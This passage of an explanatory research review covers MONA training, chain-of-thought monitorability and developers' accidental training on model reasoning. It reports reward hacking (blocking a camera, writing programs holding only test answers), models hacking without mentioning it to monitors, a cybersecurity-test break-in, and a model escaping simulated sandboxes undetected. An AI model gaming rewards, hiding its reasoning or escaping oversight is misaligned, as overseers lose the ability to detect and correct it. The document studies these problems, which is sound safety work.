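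A simulated overseer with access to the value of each state for an agent that solves the task as intended gave the approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the data released with MONA to calculate how often neural-network agents showed each behavior, then tried an overseer that had to learn from examples.

| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
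| MONA, perfect overseer | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 11.9% | 0% |

The results with the perfect overseer show that training on good approval produces the behavior the overseer approves of, but not that anyone could supply approval this good for a realistic task. The bottom row is weak evidence, because Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent mostly failed to push boxes into the hole, so it had little chance to cheat.

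Farquhar and colleagues also varied the quality of the approval and how many steps of later reward counted towards an action. With noisier approval, the agent needed more steps of reward to do well, but this also made it more likely to block the camera. More steps were safe when blocking the camera took more boxes. In another test, training with MONA stopped an agent that had always blocked the camera, which shows that MONA can remove a hack the agent already knows as well as keep it from discovering one.

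### What an agent loses by following its overseer

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, since it isn't trained to maximise total reward. Its real performance suffers when the overseer doesn't see why an action is good.

In the two-room example from the theory section, if the overseer would act as the labelling policy did, MONA trains the agent to go right and take the good action. The agent earns 2/3, which is less than the 1 it could have earned on the left but more than the 0 the overseer would have earned.

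Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that if the approval equals the true value of an expert's way of acting, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. But a real overseer can only estimate that value, so the theorem does not guarantee this performance when the overseer misjudges the future.

The researchers partly accept the objection that the agent can be no more far-sighted than its overseer. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where it played "move 37", which at first looked like a blunder to top players. The researchers write that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

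Lindner replied that people can judge ideas they could not have thought of. He told Filan that he often recognises a good research proposal that he would not have come up with himself, and that a group of experts could debate a surprising action before approving it. Filan thought move 37 might pass such a review, since Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. However, some opening moves that Go programs introduced made sense to people only after about ten more moves.

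Filan suggested measuring the loss in performance by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpassed that player. The coding and gridworld experiments can't measure this loss, because in both the overseer's judgement favoured the right approach. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for current systems, because they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

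### Approving an action and predicting its success

MONA's approval is a forecast, like the predicted-outcome scores that ReasonRAG uses. But ReasonRAG's scores come from seeing how continuations turn out, while MONA's overseer has to understand why an action should help.

In a third experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. With a language model judging the summary, the agent trained with MONA averaged about 0.4.

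The researchers then changed the approval to the reward obtained when a separate model, kept fixed during training, made the decision from each summary. The agent learned to make its summaries sound more positive or negative depending on nationality, and the other model's decisions followed the tone. Each step still received only its own credit, but the hack returned because the approval now carried information about the outcome.

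A more capable forecaster can therefore be a worse overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market whose traders notice the slanted summaries and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would approve the summaries without knowing why they worked. Filan and Lindner agreed that the risk arises when an overseer can foresee a good result but not the bad means of reaching it. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve the action, and one who foresees both can reject it.

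The table compares how four problems would affect the two kinds of score, assuming the harm in the first three doesn't show in the final result.

| Problem | Predicted success | Approval under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database to pass a test | Rewards the deletion | Penalises it if the overseer recognises the damage |
| Blocking a camera to score twice later | Rewards the preparation | Gives no credit for the later gain, even if the overseer misses the plan |
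| Writing a program that only contains the expected test answers | Rewards the trick | Rewards it too if the overseer is fooled |
| Taking a sensible-looking action that later fails | Penalises the action | May reward it |

Approval is better than prediction at catching harm along the way, but worse at catching honest mistakes whose effects appear later. The program in the third row can deceive the overseer within a single step, so MONA does not prevent this deception. Some agents in the coding experiment tried this trick, and the length penalty discouraged it.

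Farquhar and colleagues advise trainers to keep each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and the agent can't do unacceptable damage. If a single command can delete a database, even a one-command step is too large. Disapproval afterwards makes the agent less likely to repeat the deletion, but preventing the first one requires a check before the command runs.

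## Experiments on whether written reasoning stays informative under training

An overseer who checks an agent's command before it runs can also read the chain of thought the agent wrote just before issuing it. The chain of thought is a step towards the result, because what the model writes next depends partly on it. It is also evidence about the model, because it may explain what a harmless-looking command is for.

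In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to expect a language model's written reasoning to be informative. On hard tasks, the model needs the text as working memory, because any long series of dependent computations has to pass through the words it writes. Models often reason out loud on easier tasks too, though less reliably. Training on outcomes alone also puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, so the text can include things a trainer would penalise in an answer, such as a plan to cheat.

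Rewarding how the written reasoning reads can make it less informative. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a judge that sees only the text can't distinguish the reasoning that led to an answer from a plausible story about it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that penalising a model for stating bad intentions in its reasoning can stop it from stating them without stopping the behaviour.

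### Measuring what the reasoning reveals

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish four properties of a chain of thought:

- Monitorability is whether a reader can use it to tell if the model is taking dangerous actions. The reader, or monitor, may be a person or another model.
- Legibility is whether a person can follow it.
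- Coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning that a person would need to reach the same output.
- Faithfulness is whether it reflects the process inside the model that actually produced the output.

Deleting three of the five lines in the baker solution reduces coverage but leaves the remaining lines legible, while translating all five into an invented language reduces legibility but can leave coverage complete. A faithful text can also be wrong. If a model reached $78 through two mistakes that cancelled out, a record of both mistakes would be faithful, and a correct solution would not.

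Researchers can't measure faithfulness directly because they can't fully interpret what happens inside the network. Emmons and colleagues therefore had a language model grade legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. They tested five reasoning models on difficult problems and graded only responses with correct answers, because a model that is confused or doesn't need to reason may write text that is uninformative about how it works. Average legibility was between 97% and 100% of the maximum, and average coverage between 95% and 99%.

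These scores come from models with no particular reason to hide anything, and Emmons and colleagues recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even in cases where the model could not have reached its answer without written reasoning.

A more direct test is whether a monitor can use the reasoning to detect something specific. For example, a model might answer B to a question but switch to A when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours A. The monitor should flag the cases in which the hint changed the answer and clear the others. A common score, g-mean², multiplies the share of influenced cases that the monitor flags by the share of uninfluenced cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of influenced cases and clears 90% of uninfluenced ones scores 0.72,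 while one that flags everything scores zero.

### How outcome training affects disclosure

Several studies, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), have found that outcome training makes reasoning more monitorable at first, but that the improvement levels off or partly reverses with longer training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* by Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined this pattern by training two small reasoning models for 800 steps on different kinds of problems. The rewards depended only on correct answers and formatting. The table shows average changes in g-mean².

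| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Everything except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following problems, which require answers that meet stated constraints, helped most at first. They also helped when the researchers added them after training on the other data. Models that got better at solving problems did not reliably become more monitorable, and in some tests one rose while the other fell.

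Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. They found little sign that the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. Most of their tests put the hint in the prompt, so a model that discusses its prompt more thoroughly will mention more hints. But it may be no more likely to mention influences from elsewhere, such as a habit it picked up in training.

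### Hacks learned from a faulty reward

Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested influences of this kind in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They made two copies of a model and trained one on a true reward, which matched the instructions, and the other on a faulty reward. Both copies saw the same prompts, and neither reward depended on the reasoning. They did this with three models (two sizes of gpt-oss and one Nemotron model) on three tasks, with three runs each.

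| Task | Instruction | True reward favours | Faulty reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Answers within the limit | Answers over the limit |
| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | Equal scores, since people liked both equally | A score of 0.9 for Gemini's response and 0.1 for Claude's |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Programs that pass all ten tests | Programs that pass some tests but not all |

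The models trained on faulty rewards hacked 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for those trained on true rewards. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the hacks.

On the length task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, although the answer could be three times too long. On the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. On the coding task, it sometimes shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A weaker monitor did slightly worse on length and coding but no worse on judging, where the reasoning contained almost nothing for a stronger monitor to detect.

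The reasoning could also lead to a hack without revealing it. When Yan and Hewitt gave reasoning from the length task to the original, untrained models, the models exceeded the word limit in about 90% of cases. The reasoning didn't state any intention to write a long answer, but it listed so many topics that a long answer followed.

The contradiction between instruction and reward does not explain the failure. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, average monitorability was slightly lower still.

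Monitorability was low throughout training while hacking increased. The experiment therefore shows mainly that the models learned to hack without learning to mention it, and is weaker evidence that training destroyed an earlier habit of disclosure. The hacks were also simple. Writing too much or preferring Gemini doesn't require long planning, so the experiment provides little evidence about harmful plans for which a model would need its reasoning as working memory. A word count would have caught every hack on the length task, but the task represents faults that nobody has thought to check for.

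*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) supports the idea that it matters where a model's strategy is stored. It compares reinforcement learning with GEPA, which improves a model's prompt without changing its weights. Prompts that led to frequent hacking often described the hack in detail. Models that learned to hack through weight changes mentioned it less consistently, and usually in passing.

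### Describing the reward in the prompt

Yan and Hewitt's remedy also puts the strategy into words, without requiring the developer to know what is wrong with the reward:

1. During an ordinary training run, the trainer saves answers and rewards for 50 separate questions every ten steps.
2. A language model reads answers to the five questions whose rewards varied most and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
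3. The trainer tries each description in the original model's prompt and keeps the one that raises its reward most.
4. Training starts again from the original model, with the description in half of the prompts. The trainer then updates the model as if the description had not been there, so that it learns to produce the same reasoning from ordinary prompts.

The trainer adds the description to only half of the prompts because, when all of them included it, nearly every chain of thought mentioned the reward. High-scoring and low-scoring answers then mentioned it about equally often, so training did not favor such mentions.

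The researchers used two versions of g-mean². The hack score measures how well the monitor identifies individual hacks, with an allowance for those that would have happened anyway. For example, one model hacked on 67% of coding problems after training on the faulty reward and 15% after training on the true one. The faulty reward therefore accounts for about 78% of its hacks (52/67), and the monitor gets full marks for detection if it flags that share. The reward score measures how well the monitor can tell which reward the model trained on, whether or not a particular answer is a hack. These are averages over the three models:

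| Task | Hack score, ordinary | Hack score, with description | Reward score, ordinary | Reward score, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The two scores rose by 24 and 42 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The monitor now caught 85% of the hacks, and some models wrote in their reasoning that they needed to produce a buggy program.

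False alarms also increased. Some came from how a hack was defined on the coding task. A program that fails every test doesn't count as a hack, even if the reasoning correctly shows that the model was trying to fail only some of them. Other false alarms were the monitor's mistakes. On the judging task, the description of the true reward called for a tie "regardless of response quality", and the monitor flagged correctly trained models that repeated this.

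The models still hacked 79% of the time, so the method mostly made the hacking visible without stopping it. The description may be more useful than the retrained model, because a developer who reads that the reward favours Gemini's responses can fix the reward before training again.

### Training models to disclose what influenced them

A trainer can also teach a model to disclose reward hacking before any hacking starts. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained models to acknowledge when hints in the prompt influenced them. They then ran reinforcement learning in which new kinds of hints pointed to wrong answers that earned a high reward. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a Scale AI article, Siegel (2025) reports that the method raised transparency from 11% to 94%.

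In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) instead reward reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's behaviour. A second language model reads a question containing a hint, along with the trained model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts how the trained model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the trained model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the prediction is right. Training makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

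In one example, a user describes eating a donut that her husband was saving and suggests that this wasn't wrong. Before training, the model noted her opinion and gave the answer she favoured, without acknowledging that her opinion had influenced it. After training, the model reasoned that the act was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view, and gave the same answer as before. The method doesn't penalise following the hint, so leaving the hint out of the reasoning earns no extra reward.

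On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor went from detecting 12% of influenced answers to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The training also worked for new kinds of hints. But it hardly helped with hints that argued against an answer, and when the researchers changed the questions in more general ways, predictions improved by only about 2 points. Training on one of these settings did not help with the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to disclose some kinds of influence will disclose a new one.

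Anwar and colleagues try to avoid this problem by choosing no particular influence in advance. They sample several chains of thought and answers for each prompt, and reward each chain of thought for how much it tells a reader about the answer that followed:

reward = [log(probability of the answer after its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that answer after each sampled reasoning)] / length of the answer

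Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three samples. The average is 0.3, so the top line is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would add no information about the answer beyond what is in the prompt. The method focuses on the least informative samples. It also limits how much the model can change which answers follow a given text, which discourages it from giving words private meanings.

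The researchers first tested this on a model they had trained to reason briefly. They scored its reasoning for legibility and coverage combined, on a scale from 0 to 4. The shorter reasoning had lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

They also tried it on a coding model whose reasoning rarely revealed its hacks. The hack rate fell from 86% to 27%, and the share of hacks that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised that share only from 1.4% to 3.9%. Anwar and colleagues say further work is needed to test whether the gains survive more training or deliberate evasion.

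A reward for faithfulness can also measure the wrong thing. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a reward that increased when changing the reasoning changed the model's behaviour. The model could earn it by depending on whether a reasoning passage was present, regardless of what the passage contained. The reward did not measurably improve faithfulness.

Two other approaches avoid judging the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) changes the structure of training so that shortcuts show up in the reasoning while the reward still checks only the result. OpenAI's work on confessions, which *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises, has the model write a separate report after its answer. The report earns its own reward for honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task.

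### When supervising the reasoning might be worth the cost

These methods are all meant to make the reasoning a better record of how a model reaches its decisions. A developer may also want to change the reasoning itself, for example by rewarding valid inferences or discouraging offensive content. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could make the record less accurate, but they also think it might make the model reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

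They therefore don't recommend protecting the chain of thought in every case. A developer might reasonably supervise it if doing so greatly improved alignment and only slightly reduced monitorability. To decide, the developer would need to measure both effects, using behavioural tests that don't rely on the reasoning that training had changed. Otherwise, cleaner reasoning would count as evidence of better behaviour even if only the text had improved.

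Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not fully protect it either. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also change how it reasons. Showing the reasoning to users could create commercial pressure to make it look safe, which is one reason Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether developers should publish it.

### Half-finished images and text

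Rewarding an image generator's intermediate states raises a smaller version of this worry. These states are drafts of the picture, and people seldom use them to find out what the generator is optimizing for. If a reward distorts the drafts, people can usually see the damage in the finished result. In *CoRe* (2026), for example, researchers trained a video generator against a fixed reward model that scored its internal representations of videos. The reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28 and image quality also declined.

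Previews can be better evidence when a generator has to solve a problem. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) treats them as snapshots of the model's current hypothesis, and *VBVR-Pro* (2026) found that generators drew several possible routes before settling on the shortest. However, *VGI-Bench* (2026) found that solutions that changed during denoising almost never became correct. This suggests that later previews mostly show a model refining its first guess. Rewarding how these previews look could still hide the alternatives the model considered, but none of these experiments tested this.

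The worry is greater for diffusion language models, because their intermediate states can carry reasoning that doesn't appear in the final text. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied one such model from Google in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. More than 85% of the likely words at each step matched or resembled words in the final text at or near the same position, so the states were mostly readable. A monitor also did about as well reading the model's full responses as reading those of Gemma 4, a similar model that writes from left to right.

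But in one number puzzle, the model had to replace certain 3s with the word "Gold". It first wrote a 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and only then replaced it, so the final text did not show a number that was necessary for the answer. Engels and colleagues warn that future models could be much harder to read, especially after a lot of outcome-based training.

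## What developers report from their own training runs

Most of the experiments above trained small models, often for only a few hundred steps. The companies that build the largest models train them for much longer, and several have described what happened when the reward depended on intermediate states, sometimes by accident. Each account covers one or a few runs. The company decides what to publish, so outsiders usually can't check the details or learn about similar runs that went differently.

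### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe trying a process reward model (PRM) while developing a reasoning model. They abandoned it for three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from other models may be unreliable, and human labels don't scale.
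- Models learn to exploit a learned PRM, and retraining it to keep up takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

They still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

Other experiments support all three complaints. Gao and colleagues trained a model that broke its solutions into one-word steps, Qwen's automatic labels often marked sound steps as wrong, and Cheng and colleagues also concluded that reward hacking was inevitable when a PRM was the only reward. But DeepSeek published no measurements from its attempt, so readers can't tell how the PRM failed or whether later fixes would have made it work. A year earlier, *DeepSeekMath* had reported that the process version of GRPO did better than the outcome version on a smaller model.

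DeepSeek rewarded its R1-Zero model only for correct results, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. A model can therefore learn strong mathematical reasoning without step rewards, although DeepSeek did not publish a comparison with a working process reward model at that scale.

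R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. R1 is a standard example of outcome-based training, yet part of its reward depended on the language of its reasoning. Such a reward creates no obvious incentive to hide a plan, so it is probably a milder pressure than a penalty on the reasoning's content.

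DeepSeek later returned to judging reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) argues that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and that many proofs have no final answer to check. DeepSeek trained a verifier to look for errors in a finished proof and score it as a whole rather than step by step. DeepSeek then used that score to train the model that writes proofs. The proof is the output the user wants, so a judge can assess its rigour without rewarding the private reasoning that came before it.

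### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's chain of thought in a small run that was not part of any production model. Mentions of hacking fell by 61%, but solution features linked to hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

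Google also had a comparison run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking can fall even in such a run, because training might make a model hack less or make all its reasoning shorter. If the runs differ only in what the grader could see, these effects should appear in both, and the remaining difference comes from exposing the reasoning, although a single pair of runs can also differ by chance.

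The three figures probably don't measure the same thing. If openly mentioned hacks had fallen by 61% while the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, the total number of hacks would have fallen by about 45%. That is hard to reconcile with a 26% rise in the features linked to hacking, unless those features are a poor indicator of hacking. The case is therefore stronger evidence that the model's reasoning became less informative than it is that the model hacked more.

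### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar mistakes with models they later released. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, collects Anthropic's disclosures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the largest case, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It occurred only in office work, a small set of science and engineering problems, and tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface.

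A separate error had already exposed less than 0.01% of the training samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The older Opus 4 was also affected, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether rewards could depend on the model's reasoning.

Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random examples of the reward function's input could have caught the largest error. If 8% of episodes were faulty, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one. The same check would have at most about a 1% chance of finding the error that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples.

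Redwood Research also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs for such errors. The company found that graders had seen the chain of thought, against company policy, in some runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its smaller or faster models. It reported no clear loss of monitorability, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

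A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, so these disclosures are good evidence that the accidents happened. It is harder to establish whether they did any harm. Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence before publication and discusses it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI found that graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders that could not see it agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. The affected models also did not score noticeably worse on tests of monitorability.

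This rules out a large effect but not a small one. The review gives a rough calculation. Suppose that the whole training run contained ten trillion tokens, that 1.5% of them were in affected runs, and that seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time, too rarely for the comparison to detect. Then

10 trillion × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion

tokens' worth of training would have put pressure on the reasoning. The run's size is a guess, and the calculation assumes that a weak pressure on many tokens has the same effect as a strong pressure on few. But 1.5 billion tokens may be more than almost any published experiment on this question has used.

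OpenAI also deliberately rewarded certain features of the reasoning, such as sounding confident, and found that this amount of training did not change them much. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to this pressure than any of the accidents had. But rarer features might change faster. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in one chain of thought in a thousand, training could remove those mentions with little effect on a monitorability score.

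The reviewer estimated a perhaps 3% chance that OpenAI's accidents had suppressed mentions of goals such as seeking power, or something similarly concerning. Even then, the model's reasoning might still reveal a harmful action when the model took one, because the model would need to plan it. Developers would mainly have lost early evidence that the model had such goals. Overall, Redwood Research thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accidents had raised.

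### Reading the reasoning without rewarding it

Google and OpenAI both aim to read the chain of thought without using it as a reward. In one OpenAI training run that took this approach, the model received a partly finished program and instructions to make all the tests pass, while a second model monitored its reasoning, actions and outputs. OpenAI reports that the model being trained discovered two hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments, and that the team noticed both.

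OpenAI has not always had such monitoring running. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its monitoring of reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Later that year, the evaluation group METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's tests began. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September.

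A developer who reads about a hack must still decide how to respond, and the response can bring back some of the pressure. Suppose an honest program earns an average reward of 0.6 and a hack earns 1. The developer could subtract 1 from the reward for every run in which the monitor flags a hack, or could repair the tests so that the hack no longer works.

| Behaviour | Reward before | After penalising flagged runs | After repairing the tests |
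|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Known hack, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Known hack, not mentioned | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Different hack, never mentioned | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Penalising flagged runs teaches the model to leave hacks out of its reasoning, because a hack that isn't mentioned there still earns a reward of 1. Repairing the tests avoids this, but the hack in the last row still works because nobody read about it. If a developer repeats this process many times, the hacks that still earn rewards will increasingly be ones the model doesn't write about, and training will strengthen them. Yan and Hewitt's experiment, in which a monitor flagged only 18% of hacks, suggests that such hacks are easy to learn.

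The same thing can happen if a developer trains several models and releases the one whose reasoning shows the fewest signs of hacking. Redwood Research warns that selecting against hacking that people observe may favour models that misbehave in ways people are likely to miss. Repairing the tests is still better than leaving a known hack in place, but it makes the model's reasoning less reassuring to read afterwards. A developer could compensate by also checking finished programs against hidden tests.

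Rewarding the output can also change the reasoning, and this may already have happened at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He suspects the main reason is that the models don't distinguish strongly between private reasoning and output, rather than the accidents.

New models may also inherit the problem. Developers often train them partly on text from earlier models, so a model whose own reasoning never affected its reward could learn to imitate reasoning that a reward had distorted. Redwood Research thinks this inheritance and the effects of rewarding outputs could each plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading did, and that critics should not focus too narrowly on such accidents.

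### Models that need less written reasoning

A chain of thought can also become less useful because the model no longer needs it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs. One is how well models solve problems without written reasoning, since a model that does this well can leave out its working. The other is how well models can control what their reasoning contains, since a model with that control could write something misleading.

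Models were better at solving problems without written reasoning when the original model predicted text more accurately (had lower perplexity) before reinforcement learning. Some changes to their architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

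The finding about control is less reassuring than OpenAI's March 2026 report that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning. Their ability to do so increased with model size but fell quickly with more training after the initial stage, and with more time to think. The two studies may have looked at different models or kinds of training, but a developer can't assume that further reinforcement learning will keep making the reasoning harder for models to control.

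Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute produced similar results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier.

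Outside researchers reached a similar result with a wider set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

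The institute also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. These tests show what models can do when told to, but not how often they do it unprompted.

In another test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments meant to restrict what a program can do. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

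So if a model's reasoning becomes uninformative, developers can't easily fall back on monitoring its actions. The growth in silent problem-solving also doesn't require anyone to reward or penalise the reasoning text, so a policy against doing that protects against only one of the causes that make reasoning less informative.

People disagree about how much of the decline developers could avoid. Davies and Bearman note media reports that Astra uses a looped architecture, which would let it do more reasoning internally before writing each word, though OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than architectural changes. The November study found that both can contribute. If Korbak is right about Astra, a developer could preserve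 monitorability mainly by limiting how capable the underlying model becomes, which would be a much bigger sacrifice than choosing a different architecture.

### What developers could disclose

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from several leading developers, called for more attention to monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that their paper asked developers to report declines in monitorability, and that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of its authors. OpenAI reported what it called a substantial decline for Astra but released the model anyway. It said it would not accept further decline beyond a certain limit, though Gizmodo notes that it did not explain how it might define that limit.

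Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly report five indicators, which they chose from 21 candidates. Each corresponds to a condition necessary for monitoring to work.

| Condition | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for complex tasks | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and to details of the architecture |
| People can read the reasoning | A legibility score |
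| The reasoning reflects how the model reached its output | Scores on a range of faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
| Reading the reasoning adds something | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone |

Davies and Bearman looked at what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. At least one company had reported each of the five indicators, but none had reported all five. The companies also used their own private tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their scores. Davies and Bearman therefore want independent evaluators to repeat the audit with deeper access. A developer might object that competitors could train their own models on its models' raw reasoning, which is one reason to limit access to qualified outsiders.

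Regular reporting would reveal a gradual decline in monitorability before it led to an accident. It might also help developers who would accept the drawbacks of preserving monitorability if they knew their competitors were doing the same. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that Astra is a warning about relying on reputation, because OpenAI drew heavy criticism for the decline and still released the model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a writer using the name draganover makes the narrower request that every leading developer publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

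None of the five indicators would directly show how much of a model's training had exposed its reasoning to a reward. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accidents became public because the companies found and disclosed them. To find such accidents on a large scale, Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in a random sample of training runs and checking whether the reward changes. Outside evaluators with access to the reward functions could run the same test.
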